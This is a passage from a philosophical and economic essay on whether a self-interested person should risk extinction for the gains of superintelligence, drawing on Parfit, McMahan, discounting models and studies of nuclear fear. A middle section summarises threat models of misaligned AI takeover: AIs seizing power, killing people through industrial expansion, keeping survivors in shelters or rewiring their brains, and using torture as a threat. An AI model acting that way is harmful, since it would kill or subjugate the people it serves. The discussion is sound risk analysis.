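(1 − M) × (1 − m)

The risks of extinction and ordinary death enter the model in the same way, so a self-interested person has no reason to distinguish between them. This result agrees with the deprivation account but isn't independent evidence for it, because the model includes only what she consumes while alive.

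Growiec and Prettner then replace the individual with a dynasty that adds up the utility of all its members and has a constant birth rate b. Its discount factor is

(1 − M) × (1 − m) × (1 + b)

If births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms cancel and leave 1 − M. Having children then fully protects the dynasty against individual deaths, but not against extinction, which kills the children too.

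They also take the perspective of Richard Dawkins's "selfish gene". A child carries only about half of a parent's genome, so one birth doesn't make up for one death. They represent this by raising 1 + b to a power α between 0 and 1, which makes children only a partial hedge against death. The table shows the resulting discount rates for a yearly death risk of 2.5%, a constant population and an illustrative α of 0.5.

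| Perspective | Yearly discount with no extinction risk | Yearly discount with 1% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Genetic lineage | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Dynasty | 0% | 1% |

Extinction risk makes everyone more impatient by about the same amount, whether or not they care about their descendants. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise a greater danger of extinction have less incentive to invest in preventing it. They except measures that people believe will work, because expecting a lower risk would make people more patient again. The model also implies that if everyone knew the exact date of extinction, they would discount the years before it only for their own mortality.

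Paradoxically, halving a persistent extinction risk adds more expected years when the risk is smaller. For a dynasty of constant size, a 1% yearly risk of extinction leaves an expected future of 100 years, and a 2% risk leaves 50. Halving the 1% risk therefore adds 100 years, while halving the 2% risk adds only 50. The reverse holds for a one-time danger. Deflecting an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting us next year is worth far more than deflecting one with a 1% chance. If launching superintelligence is a one-time risk, a higher risk gives people more reason to make it safer.

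The daughter's survival is a hedge against her father's death only in the sense that it preserves the dynasty's total utility, because the model adds up her consumption along with his. He still loses his 30 years. The model also assumes a dynasty too large to die out by chance, whereas he has one child.

### Genes and people

Genes have no well-being, so nothing is good or bad for them. Calling a gene "selfish" describes which genes tend to spread, and a person has no prudential reason to spread his own. If the father had adopted his daughter, her death would not end his genetic line, but he would love her just as much. A sperm donor might have twenty genetic children he has never met, and their deaths would mean nothing to him personally.

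Broad gave a similar explanation of self-referential altruism at the level of societies. A society whose members would make sacrifices for it, and for smaller groups within it, would tend to outlast both a society of egoists and one whose members were just as ready to sacrifice themselves for outsiders. Its attitudes would then spread by conquest and prestige. He thought a Neutralist could use this history to explain why common sense favours family and country even if Neutralism is true. It may also explain why the father finds it so natural to treat his daughter's interests as his own. But a society can flourish because parents give up their lives for their children, even if the sacrifice doesn't make those parents any better off.

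## Does the answer change if personal identity is not what matters?

The father can't simply add his daughter's years to his own, because she is a different person. The woman will clearly be the same person at 41 as she is at 40. But if the gamble succeeds she may live to 940, and by then she may share no memories, plans or friends with her 40-year-old self. We get a break-even risk of 97% only if we count those late years as fully hers. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that being the same person is not what we should care about when we care about our own futures. If he is right, winning the gamble may be worth much less to her than we assumed in calculating that risk.

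### What a person's survival consists in

Parfit was a reductionist about personal identity. He thought a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological connections, with no soul or other further fact involved. He compared people with nations and political parties. When the French Socialist Party split in two in 1881, someone who knew exactly what had happened might still have asked whether the old party had survived as one of the new ones, but there would have been nothing left to find out. Parfit thought the question "Am I about to die?" could be empty in the same way, though he admitted that this is very hard to believe about oneself.

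He distinguished two psychological relations. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping the same belief or character trait. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. At 80, the woman may remember little of what she did at 40, but she remembers much of yesterday, when she remembered much of the day before, and so on back to 40. Such a chain could last a thousand years, but connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens with time.

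To find out whether identity matters apart from these relations, Parfit imagined a man who divides. He is one of identical triplets, and an accident has fatally damaged his body and his brothers' brains. Surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother's body. Two people wake up, and each has his character and seems to remember his life. People have survived with half a working brain, so it seems the man would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded. But he can't be both of the people who wake up, since they are two different people who could live separate lives, and nothing could make him one rather than the other. Parfit concluded that the best description is that he is neither.

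Strictly speaking, then, the man no longer exists. Yet his relation to each of the two resulting people contains everything it would have contained if only one transplant had worked, and it is hard to see how a second success could be as bad as death. Parfit compared someone who thinks otherwise to a man who regards taking a drug that would double his years of life as dying. He concluded that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter. They normally accompany identity, but in this case they hold without it.

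This matters in practice even though nobody actually divides, because identity is all or nothing, while connectedness comes in degrees. Parfit argued that a person can rationally care less about her distant future if she will have few connections with it. One could object that all parts of her future are equally *hers*, but he replied that this is true only in the trivial sense in which all her relatives are equally her relatives. Birds are also her relatives, since they share an ancestor with her, but that doesn't entitle them to as large a share of her estate as her children.

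### A smaller prize

In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan holds that the strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and how closely she is related to herself at that later time. The simplest version multiplies the two. He thinks this explains why the death of a young adult is worse for the victim than the death of a fetus. A fetus loses more years, but it has hardly any psychological connection to the person who would have lived them.

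The woman of 40 might have almost as little connection to herself at 940. Parfit imagined people whose bodies last forever but whose psychological connections hold only over limited periods, such as 500 years. When one of them says he once explored the Himalayas, his listeners can't assume he remembers it or has anything in common with the explorer. Parfit suggested that such people could use "I" only for the parts of their lives closest to them, and speak of the rest as past and future selves.

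Suppose that a person's concern for her later self falls by a constant proportion c each year as her connections weaken. If her yearly death rate is m, the rest of her life is worth 1/(m + c) years at full concern. Bostrom uses death rates of 1 in 40 without superintelligence and 1 in 1,400 with it, so

break-even risk = 1 − (1/1,400 + c)/(1/40 + c)

The rates of decline in the table are illustrative, not measurements.

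| Yearly fall in concern | Value of refusing, in years at full concern | Value of success | Break-even risk | Break-even risk if life after success is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 33 | 175 | 81% | 90% |
| 1% | 29 | 93 | 69% | 85% |
| 2% | 22 | 48 | 54% | 77% |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 32% | 66% |

If her concern for her future self falls by 2% a year, half of it remains after 35 years. This roughly fits Parfit's remark that a person may be almost as closely connected to herself next year as to herself tomorrow, but is much less closely connected to herself in forty years. At 5%, her concern halves every 14 years, which seems fast for most adults.

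If concern instead fell linearly to zero over 500 years, the period in Parfit's story, the break-even risk would be about 83%.

Bostrom's discount for time has the same mathematical effect as a discount for weakening psychological connections, but a different basis. Suppose doctors freeze the woman tonight and revive her in 300 years with the same memories and character. If she discounts time itself by 3% a year, her life after revival is worth about a ten-thousandth of its full value to her now. If she discounts only for weakening connections, it is worth as much as if she woke tomorrow. Someone who discounts by 3% a year for time and 2% for lost connections is in the bottom row of the table.

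### Does gradual change remove the reason to live on?

Glannon (2002), in *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives*, argued that a life much longer than the present norm would be undesirable. Harris (2002), in *A Response to Walter Glannon*, summarises the central argument as the claim that extending our biological lives would not extend our psychological lives to match, and that beyond a certain point we could lose our personal identity.

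But a person who changes gradually never reaches an age at which this gives her a reason to stop living. At 500, the woman may have few links with herself at 40, but she has many with herself at 501. If her concern falls by 2% a year and her death rate stays the same, the rest of her life is worth 48 years to her at 500, as it was just after the gamble succeeded. Forgetting might even help, since someone who remembered every concert she had attended could grow tired of music. Gradual change does weaken her reason at 40 to risk her life for the sake of her five-hundredth year. Glannon's point about psychological change is therefore a better objection to the gamble than to long life.

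A defender of the gamble could appeal to the same chain. At 40, the woman cares about herself at 41, who will care about herself at 42, and so on for centuries. But if concern falls by 2% at each link, the chain produces the same 2% discount. The prize keeps its full value only if no concern is lost at any link, which would be true if continuity were all that mattered. Parfit rejected that view on the grounds that he could stop loving everyone he now loved without any break in continuity, and he would greatly regret that change.

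He did think that continuity matters as well as connectedness, though. Suppose a tenth of the woman's concern rests on continuity and never fades, while the rest falls by 2% a year. Refusing is then worth 24 years, and success is worth about 183 because even slight concern for her distant self adds up over 1,400 years. The break-even risk therefore rises from 54% to 87%.

McMahan's account leaves less room for undiminished concern, because he thinks psychological continuity normally weakens with time too. He allows that bare continuity of consciousness could matter a little. If he were about to lose all his memories, beliefs and desires while his brain remained conscious, and torture would follow immediately, he thinks it would be rational for him to fear the torture. But he thinks such continuity supports much weaker concern, if any, about future benefits, especially distant ones.

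The interests that the woman would have at 900 don't strengthen her reason to take the gamble either. McMahan compares abortion with an injury before birth. The injury can frustrate strong interests that the child will later have, even if the fetus has only a weak interest in avoiding it, whereas an abortion prevents those later interests from ever existing. Refusing the gamble is more like the abortion in this respect, because if the woman dies at 82, she will never have the interests she would have had at 900.

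Some losses of connection may be welcome. Parfit mentions a person who is glad to lose his laziness, his nicotine addiction and his fear of flying. He also imagines someone who cares only about socialism and Wagner and should dread becoming a tone-deaf floating voter almost as much as death. If a thousand years would make the woman wiser and kinder, she may care a good deal about her later self despite having little in common with her. A single yearly rate can't reflect the difference between welcome and unwelcome changes, and she may have no way of knowing which kind to expect.

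### Longer life in a copy

The value of a longer life also depends on how a person gets it. Bostrom leaves out the possibility that superintelligence will transfer people's minds to computers and keep backup copies, which could make lives far longer than 1,400 years. Parfit discusses a similar case from Nagel, in which everyone over 30 enters a machine once a year. The machine destroys the person's brain and body and builds a replica that has the same psychology but has not aged.

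Parfit thought that a person's relation to her replica is about as good as ordinary survival, because it doesn't matter what causes the psychological connections. McMahan disagrees. He counts two mental states as connected only if they are states of the same functioning brain matter, so if he were about to be replaced by a replica, he would have no self-interested reason to care what happened afterward. If a launch could lengthen lives only by copying people, he would have no selfish reason to risk extinction for those extra years, whereas Parfit could value them as much as any others. Treatments that rejuvenate a person's existing brain would avoid this dispute.

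### What an ordinary death leaves behind

Parfit also found that his death seemed less bad after he accepted reductionism. Before then, his life had seemed to him like "a glass tunnel" with darkness at the end. On his new view, death would break the direct connections between his present experiences and any future ones, but looser relations would remain. People would have some memories of his life, and his ideas and advice might influence what they thought or did.

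Extinction would break these relations too. A teacher's former pupils may go on using what she taught them for fifty years after her death, but not if everyone dies with her. Anyone who takes comfort in these relations, as Parfit did, therefore has a reason to think that dying with everyone is worse than ordinary death.

This explains only part of his comfort. He was also relieved to think that death doesn't destroy anything as deep as he had supposed, and this applies equally to death in an extinction. He described the change as his own reaction and said that other people might react differently.

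The looser relations also fall well short of survival. After the man divides, both resulting people inherit his intentions and will carry them out unless they change their minds. But the medical researcher can't make her colleague finish the cure merely by intending it. A pupil's memories of a teacher are also quite different from the teacher's own memories.

Suppose that these relations are nevertheless worth a twentieth as much to the woman as her remaining life. If concern falls by 2% a year, including them lowers the break-even risk only from 54% to 53%, because a few traces in other people's minds are worth little compared with decades of life. Anyone who has already counted the success of the researcher's cure as part of her own good would be counting it twice by including it here.

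Weaker concern for the future also affects the comparison indirectly, by shrinking the loss that both kinds of death share. If the woman's concern falls by 2% a year, the 42 years she loses by dying tonight are worth about 28 years at full concern. If extinction would also waste past work worth three years to her, that extra loss equals 11% of the value of her remaining life instead of 7%, provided she cares as much as before about what she did when she was younger.

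### Surviving as humankind

Mark Johnston, who compared Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme, claims in *Surviving Death* that after an ordinary death, good people literally live on in later humanity. This is a much bolder claim than Altshuler's suggestion that we may survive through the traces we leave.

The *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death* explains that Johnston distinguishes people who are good enough from people who are extremely good. A person is good to the extent that she sees herself as one among many people whose needs are equally real and pressing. Someone who is good enough can "see through" death, because she cares about the flourishing of individual people, which will continue without her. An extremely good person actually survives, and her further existence consists in "the onward rush of mankind", including every new baby. Johnston's account involves nothing supernatural,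 as he denies that there is a persisting self and calls our identities "Protean", so that who we are can follow the pattern of our concern for the future.

If Johnston is right, an extremely good woman loses very little by dying an ordinary death at 40, while extinction would really end her life. She would gain almost nothing from 1,400 years in her present body and would risk all the lives in which she could expect to continue, so her break-even risk would be close to zero. But someone who gives her own life special priority doesn't meet the condition for surviving in this way, so Johnston's view gives a selfish person no reason to expect to outlive her body if she refuses the gamble.

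It is also hard to see how caring about later people could amount to *being* them. A baby born next year will have none of the good woman's memories or intentions and no part of her brain, so neither Parfit's relations nor McMahan's connect the two. On Johnston's view, if two good women die tonight, both live on in the same people, although they were never the same person. Johnston can reply that this objection assumes the persisting selves he rejects, but then he needs to explain why we should call what remains survival.

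Galen Strawson, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books, disagrees with Johnston's reasons and denies that he would survive on Johnston's terms. The Times Higher Education reviewer questions whether anyone can make the case for literal survival in other people, and whether good people have to be so self-effacing.

### If identity does matter

A non-reductionist can reject nearly all of these adjustments. Parfit quotes Roderick Chisholm, who thought that if someone about to divide asked "Will I be Lefty?", the answer would be simply yes or no, even if all our usual tests of identity failed. On this view, the woman of 940 either is or isn't the woman who took the gamble. If she is, the later years are fully hers, however little she remembers. She may hate the idea of forgetting everyone she now loves, but although forgetting them would make the later life less good for her, it would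 still be her life. Unless she discounts time itself, Bostrom's 97% still holds, and being remembered by other people does not replace being alive.

Richard Swinburne, also a non-reductionist, drew a more drastic conclusion. He claimed that if survival were nothing more than physical and psychological continuity, as Parfit believed, it would have no value in itself, and we ought to be indifferent whether we live or die. Self-interest would then give the woman no reason to take or refuse the gamble. Parfit had found no argument that refuted either this view or the more moderate view that psychological connections justify special concern for one's own future, and he thought both were defensible.

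On the moderate view, reductionism weakens the case for the gamble in two ways, mainly by reducing the value of the possible gain. The size of the effect depends on the person's age and on whether any concern remains once direct connections are lost. For a man of 80 with a 1 in 8 chance of dying each year, the break-even risk is still 86% if his concern falls by 2% a year and 71% if it falls by 5%. He can want the gamble without caring about a stranger in the year 3000, because it could give him another twenty years as someone very like himself.

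## Could an AI catastrophe be worse for an individual than death?

The break-even risks so far are based on only two possible outcomes of an extinction gamble: a person gets a longer or better life, or she dies, which counts as zero. Bostrom gives life before and after the launch only positive quality weights. He suggests that the tolerable risk of misaligned superintelligence, which goes badly against its developers' intentions, could be "plausibly as high as 100%", because it is far from certain that such a system would kill everyone. This treats survival under a misaligned AI as better than death, but if life afterwards were bad enough, it would be worse than extinction.

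A fate is worse than death for a person if the rest of her life would have negative value for her. On the deprivation account, dying would then be good for her.

### Lives below zero

Health economists try to measure such states with the EQ-5D questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. As *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland* explains, researchers convert the answers into a number on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. A negative number means people value the state as worse than being dead. These numbers affect decisions about medicines. NICE, the British body that assesses whether medicines are cost-effective, confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt a new set, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

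To find the numbers, interviewers usually ask people how many years of life they would trade for better health. *Time trade-off* points out that this can't work for states worse than death, since nobody can live a negative number of years. *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off* describes one solution. The respondent imagines ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state, and says how many healthy years on their own would be equally good. Then

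value of the state = (healthy years − 10)/10

If someone considers four healthy years as good as ten healthy years plus ten bad ones, the bad state has a value of −0.6. If they would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the bad ones, its value is −1, the lowest the formula allows.

In ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, based on interviews with 1,200 adults, the worst health state has a value of −0.567 on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. A year in that state would cancel out a little over half a year of full health. But which states count as worse than death depends heavily on the method. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) found that 5.1% of the 3,125 possible states were worse than death, compared with more than a third in an older set. It also depends on the person. *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*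 (Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, 2022) proposes that each respondent has their own threshold of severity beyond which a state becomes worse than death.

Many seriously ill people rate some ordinary medical conditions as equal to death or worse. CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?* describes a survey of 180 patients at a Philadelphia hospital. According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 68.9% gave that rating to bowel and bladder incontinence, and 67.2% gave it to needing a breathing tube to live. Advisory Board's *What's worse than death?* (2016) reports the researchers' warning that patients may underestimate how well they would adapt. People imagining life after an AI takeover could easily make the same mistake.

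To include such a fate in the gamble, let its value be −w, in units of the remaining life the person would have if she refused. For someone with 40 years left,

w = years the fate lasts × badness of each year / 40

A year has a badness of 1 if it is as bad as an ordinary year is good, and a badness of 100 if it would take a hundred ordinary years to make up for it.

### Who would survive a takeover?

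In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25% chance that everyone dies. If some people survive, he expects around 35% of the population to die on average, so the expected share of the population that dies is about half (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51).

Most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial expansion. AIs that cared nothing for people might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use. Greenblatt therefore thinks even very slight concern for humans might save them. The AIs might have picked up that concern in training, or they might expect aliens who care about humans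 to reward them for keeping people alive. His estimate also includes smaller risks that the AIs would kill people to make the takeover easier or because they wanted to.

One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI with slight concern for people need not give them even a small share of its resources. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her money on apples. An AI might slightly prefer a world with people in it and still find a better use for the Earth. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources, which he thinks humans often show. But after further discussion, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, from about 25% to about 35%.

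These are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". They still matter to the selfish gambler, because the more likely she is to survive a takeover, the more she needs to know what her life would be like afterwards. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that everyone would die, she has much less reason to worry about fates worse than death.

Greenblatt's figures also can't simply replace the risk of death in the formula. He counts a person as dead if the AIs change her against her will in a way she would consider at least as bad as death. Some of his "deaths" might therefore be worth less than zero.

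### A painful death, or life among the last survivors

A catastrophe could be worse than a peaceful death simply because it involved more suffering. In *Not all extinctions are equal*, Akova (2026) describes extinction scenarios that differ greatly in how much people suffer. In one, an AI takes control of weapons of mass destruction and billions of people die in agony. In another, a small group releases an odourless gas and everyone dies quickly without suffering. He doesn't estimate how likely these scenarios are.

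An AI that expected resistance would have a reason to kill quickly, but a quick method such as an engineered virus might still be very painful. Suppose dying takes a month with a badness of 100. For someone with 40 years left, w is about 0.2, so this death is about a fifth worse than a painless one. If every death in a gamble with a 10% risk were this bad, the added suffering would reduce the gamble's value by only 2% of the value of her remaining life. Ordinary deaths can also involve weeks of pain, so the difference between this death and an ordinary one is smaller than these figures suggest.

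Survivors of a near-extinction might suffer for longer. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes events that kill "almost all" humans, which would leave a few people alive. In a study of 29 seriously ill older people discussed in SAGE Palliative Medicine (2022), being unable to maintain human connections was one of the most common features of states worse than death. This supports the idea that a lone survivor's life could be worse than being dead. But a group of a few hundred people could still have friendships, and people without doctors or a reliable food supply would probably not live long. Five years with a badness of 0.5 give a w of only 0.06.

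### Permanent subjection

The AIs might keep people alive without giving them much of a life. Greenblatt thinks AIs that cared very slightly about humans might still destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. A reader suggested to him that aliens might pay to have humans kept in "a pretty nice zoo" designed partly for other purposes.

How bad this would be depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist would not object to life in a comfortable zoo. If the AIs rewired people's brains to make them delighted with their new rulers, a hedonist might even say the gamble had succeeded, whereas Greenblatt counts such rewiring as death. Someone whose list of goods includes autonomy would think both lives lacked something important. But people in the zoo could still enjoy music and each other's company, so their lives might well be worth living.

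People could also use AI to rule over others. Akova notes that a totalitarian order that nobody could ever overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe even if no one died. A commenter on *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests that "permanent, total victory for my ideological enemies" is a bad end people can easily picture. This is plausible because a ruler whose AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials would have little reason to fear disobedience. Estimates of its likelihood are very weak. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggests "in rough, nebulous terms" that AI will erode human autonomy over 10% of our future, but this is little more than the midpoint between two other guesses.

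Many people under dictatorships today want to go on living, so losing political freedom doesn't by itself make a life worse than death. Prisoners in a labour camp might judge differently. A ruler with complete control would have less need for terror than past dictators had, although some past dictators used far more of it than they needed.

### Deliberate suffering

Some researchers study risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, which are possible futures with vastly more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. Most of the victims might be digital minds that don't exist yet, so this research is less directly relevant to a self-interested person, who needs to know only how likely she is to be a victim. If an AI tortured software copies of her, Parfit would think she had almost as much reason to fear it as her own torture, while McMahan would think she had no self-interested reason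 to fear it.

A common explanation of how AIs might cause such suffering is that they could use it as a threat. If one AI cares about people, another could threaten to hurt them unless it gets what it wants. Greenblatt mentions this possibility and says it would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. But a threat is useful only against someone who cares about the victims, and carrying it out takes resources. An AI that had already defeated every rival would have nobody left on Earth to threaten.

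AIs might also develop strange goals involving people, since their training data contains so much about people. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely to make them want to kill or harm people, because on reflection they would probably prefer something less specific than keeping the humans now alive in a particular condition. He estimates an 8% chance that, after a takeover, AIs would cause many deaths because they actively want to kill people or do something as bad as killing them. He does not separately estimate the chance of prolonged torture.

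People who work on AI safety worry more about a near miss. An AI that cared nothing for humans would probably kill them, but one whose designers had almost succeeded in giving it human values might keep people alive in dreadful conditions. For example, it might value human life but not happiness, and prevent people in terrible pain from dying. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that near misses would usually be dreadful. A near miss might equally give people a good but rather dull life.

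Deliberate suffering differs from all the other cases because somebody has to keep the victim alive. Neglect might make a person's life awful, but would also tend to shorten it.

### Adding a third outcome

Suppose the gamble has a probability x of death and a probability y of a fate worth −w. If it succeeds, the payoff ratio is k, and refusing is worth 1. Then accepting is better for the person if

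(1 − x − y) × k − y × w > 1

With a 10% risk of death and a 1% risk of the worse fate, accepting is better when k is 35 unless w is above about 3,000. When k is 2, refusing is better if w is above 78. The table gives illustrative values for a person with 40 years left.

| Fate | Years | Badness of each year | w | Defeats the gamble if k = 2? | Defeats it if k = 35? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life among the last survivors | 5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | No | No |
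| Harsh subjection for a normal lifespan | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | No |
| Harsh subjection with life extension | 1,400 | 0.5 | 17.5 | No | No |
| Torture for a normal lifespan | 40 | 100 | 100 | Yes | No |
| Torture with life extension | 1,400 | 100 | 3,500 | Yes | Yes |

Duration alone doesn't defeat either gamble here. If no year can have a badness above 1, even 1,400 terrible years give a w of only 35. We can't use the health surveys to check whether that limit is realistic, because the formula produces it automatically. A person could instead ask herself how many good days she would give up to avoid one day of the worst pain she can imagine. If the answer is a hundred, torture has a badness of about 100 for her.

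Multiplying years by a fixed badness per year is also crude. *Mapping EQ-5D utilities to GBD 2010 and GBD 2013 disability weights* cites evidence that poor health becomes more intolerable the longer it lasts, which would make w grow faster than duration. If people adapted instead, w would grow more slowly.

The gap between 78 and 3,000 overstates how much protection a large prize offers, because technology that can keep people alive for 1,400 good years can probably keep them alive for 1,400 bad ones. If the bad fate lasts as long as the good one, w is k times the badness of each year. The gamble then fails when that badness exceeds 39 if k is 2, and 86 if k is 35.

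Discounting makes duration matter less. If a person's concern for her future self falls by 2% a year, even endless suffering counts for no more than 50 years of suffering at full concern. But people may not discount good and bad futures equally. McMahan, for example, thinks bare continuity of consciousness gives us more reason to fear torture than to look forward to pleasures. Someone who agrees with him may have a k of about 2 and a very large w, which would give her one of the strongest selfish reasons to refuse.

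### Should a tiny probability decide?

We can also rearrange the formula to find the largest acceptable probability of the worse fate:

y = ((1 − x) × k − 1)/(k + w)

With k at 35, x at 10% and w at a million, she should refuse if y is above about 1 in 33,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of eternal torture by AI that accurately. If someone objects that 1 in 33,000 is far too high an estimate of y, a pessimist can imagine a fate a thousand times worse, which would lower the threshold about a thousandfold.

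Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger demands your wallet and says he will otherwise use magic to torture you for a trillion years. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply the tiny probability that he is telling the truth by the enormous harm, it seems you should pay. Most people think something is wrong with this reasoning, though they disagree about what.

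One suggestion is to ignore any probability below some cutoff. But any cutoff seems arbitrary, and many risks that each fall below it can add up to one that does not. Another suggestion is that there is a limit to how bad a life can be, so w never exceeds some maximum. In addition, anyone who includes a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion years of torture should also include the chance of a trillion years of bliss, and there is little evidence for either figure.

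None of this helps a gambler who thinks the chance of a terrible fate is 1%, because people insure against many risks that are no more likely. The objection is also weak when k is 2, because the gamble would then be a bad one even if the torture lasted forty years rather than a trillion.

### The risks of refusing

Refusing doesn't guarantee an ordinary life. Bostrom thinks a pause in AI development could backfire in several ways, and some of these might lead to permanent subjection. Governments might build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause and drift towards totalitarianism, or a shift to military work could make it easier for a few people to seize power. Even without such disasters, many people who refuse will spend the end of their lives in conditions that the hospital patients rated as no better than death. A successful superintelligence might cure some of these conditions.

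Let z be the probability of an equally terrible fate if the person refuses. Refusing is then worth (1 − z) − z × w, so when w is large, the choice depends mostly on the difference between y and z. If both are 1%, w cancels out, and a gamble with a 10% risk of death is worth taking even if k is only 2. If z is 0.5% instead, the gamble is not worth taking when w exceeds about 157, compared with 78 when z is zero. If the terrible fate is more likely after refusing than after accepting, a larger w favours the gamble.

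Waiting for safer AI can reduce the risk of death without reducing the risk of the worse fate. Suppose that k is 35, w is 1,000, and years of safety work cut the risk of death from 20% to 10%, but near misses raise the risk of the worse fate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The value of launching falls slightly, from 27.0 to 26.3, even before we count the chance of dying during the wait. If the risk of the worse fate instead stays at 0.1%, the value rises to 30.5. A selfish person who wants to wait therefore needs to know which kinds of failure the safety work prevents, as well as how much it lowers her risk of death.

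## How does expecting extinction affect people's lives?

A person who expects human extinction can be worse off for decades, even if it never happens. She might sleep badly, decide against having children or lose interest in her work.

The size of these harms is also the closest we have to a test of Scheffler's afterlife conjecture, for which he offered no data. Nobody has lived in a world where everyone is infertile, but many people have thought the end might be close. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports Gallup figures showing that, at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. If certain extinction would make people lose confidence in what they do, a serious chance of it should have some similar effect.

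### Growing up with the bomb

Many teenagers at that time expected something close to extinction. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues* reports on 10,720 high school students in New Jersey. Half felt anxious about an accidental war, a quarter expected a nuclear war involving the United States, and a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast. Most did not believe long-term survival was possible after the first nuclear exchanges.

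Yet American teenagers as a group did not give up on the future. *Some Recent Trends in the Aspirations, Concerns, and Behaviors* uses large surveys of high school seniors in the classes of 1975 to 1984. Concern about nuclear war rose substantially over those years, but most seniors still planned and hoped for marriage, children and material comfort. The later classes worried more about whether they would get these things and put more weight on job security and income, which suggests that they still saw a point in ordinary life. These overall results could hide a minority who did despair, since the seniors who expected to die in a war may have answered quite differently from the rest.

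In *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*, researchers used the same annual surveys to look for that minority. They combined several questions into one measure of concern about nuclear war and another of despair over it, and the two hardly correlated. Concerned students tended to take an interest in government and to believe that they could influence it. So concern and despair seem to be different reactions, and only despair resembles what Scheffler predicts. Students who feared nuclear war could also at least join a campaign, whereas nobody in Scheffler's scenarios can stop the asteroid or cure the infertility.

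*High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* describes young people as having learned to cope as they became more aware of the threat. This might mean that people can adapt, but one way to cope with a threat is not to think about it, which is much easier when the threat is a war that may never happen than when no child has been born for 25 years.

The best evidence of lasting harm comes from Finland, where researchers measured fear first and mental health years later. For *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (2004), Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues questioned about 1,500 adolescents, with an average age of nearly 17, in the two months before the Gulf War of January 1991. Five years later, those who had been more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to have a common mental disorder. Only 47% had agreed to the follow-up, although they didn't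 differ materially from the others. Because the fear was measured first, the later disorders can't have caused it, but some teenagers may simply have been more anxious people, and so more likely both to fear a war and to become ill. In *Nuclear Issues and Student Anxiety*, Schell found that the students who were most anxious in general were also the most anxious about nuclear issues.

### Saving for a future that may not come

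People's spending and saving may reveal more than what they tell researchers. The economist Joel Slemrod thought that the threat of nuclear war makes people save less because they expect to have less time. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 2% chance each year of dying in a nuclear war. If she puts money aside for twenty years, her estimate implies a 33% chance that she will die in a nuclear war before she can spend it.

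In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), Slemrod found that the perceived threat of nuclear war had a large and statistically significant effect on private saving in the United States, but he did not consider his tests conclusive. The published version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), added several alternative measures of the perceived threat to a standard model of saving. Such tests are hard to interpret because much else changed in the American economy between the 1940s and the 1980s.

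He then compared nineteen countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990). The net private saving rate was about 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten points higher. That seems too large to be the effect of fear alone. The share of Americans who put the chance of a world war at 50% or more fell by 23 points between 1983 and 1989, so by this estimate their saving rate should have risen by more than nine points, but no such rise occurred. Countries where people feared war presumably differed in other ways that also affected saving.

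Russett and Slemrod avoided this problem by using telephone surveys from April and October 1990 to compare individuals. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving money and more likely to be running down their savings. The difference remained after they controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

Even if fear does reduce saving, this only weakly supports Scheffler. As in Growiec and Prettner's model, a selfish person who may die young has a reason to spend sooner, whether or not everyone else dies too. She needn't have lost confidence in anything, and she may enjoy spending the money, for example on a trip to Italy. The saving studies suggest that people take the danger seriously enough to act on it, but they provide little evidence about whether it makes their lives worse.

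### "Humanity is doomed"

*Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger and more recent survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, with 1,000 in each of ten countries. Of these, 55.7% said that climate change made them think humanity is doomed, and 54.8% said it made them think the things they most value will be destroyed. The second belief is close to the loss Scheffler has in mind when he argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last. More than 45% said that their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily lives.

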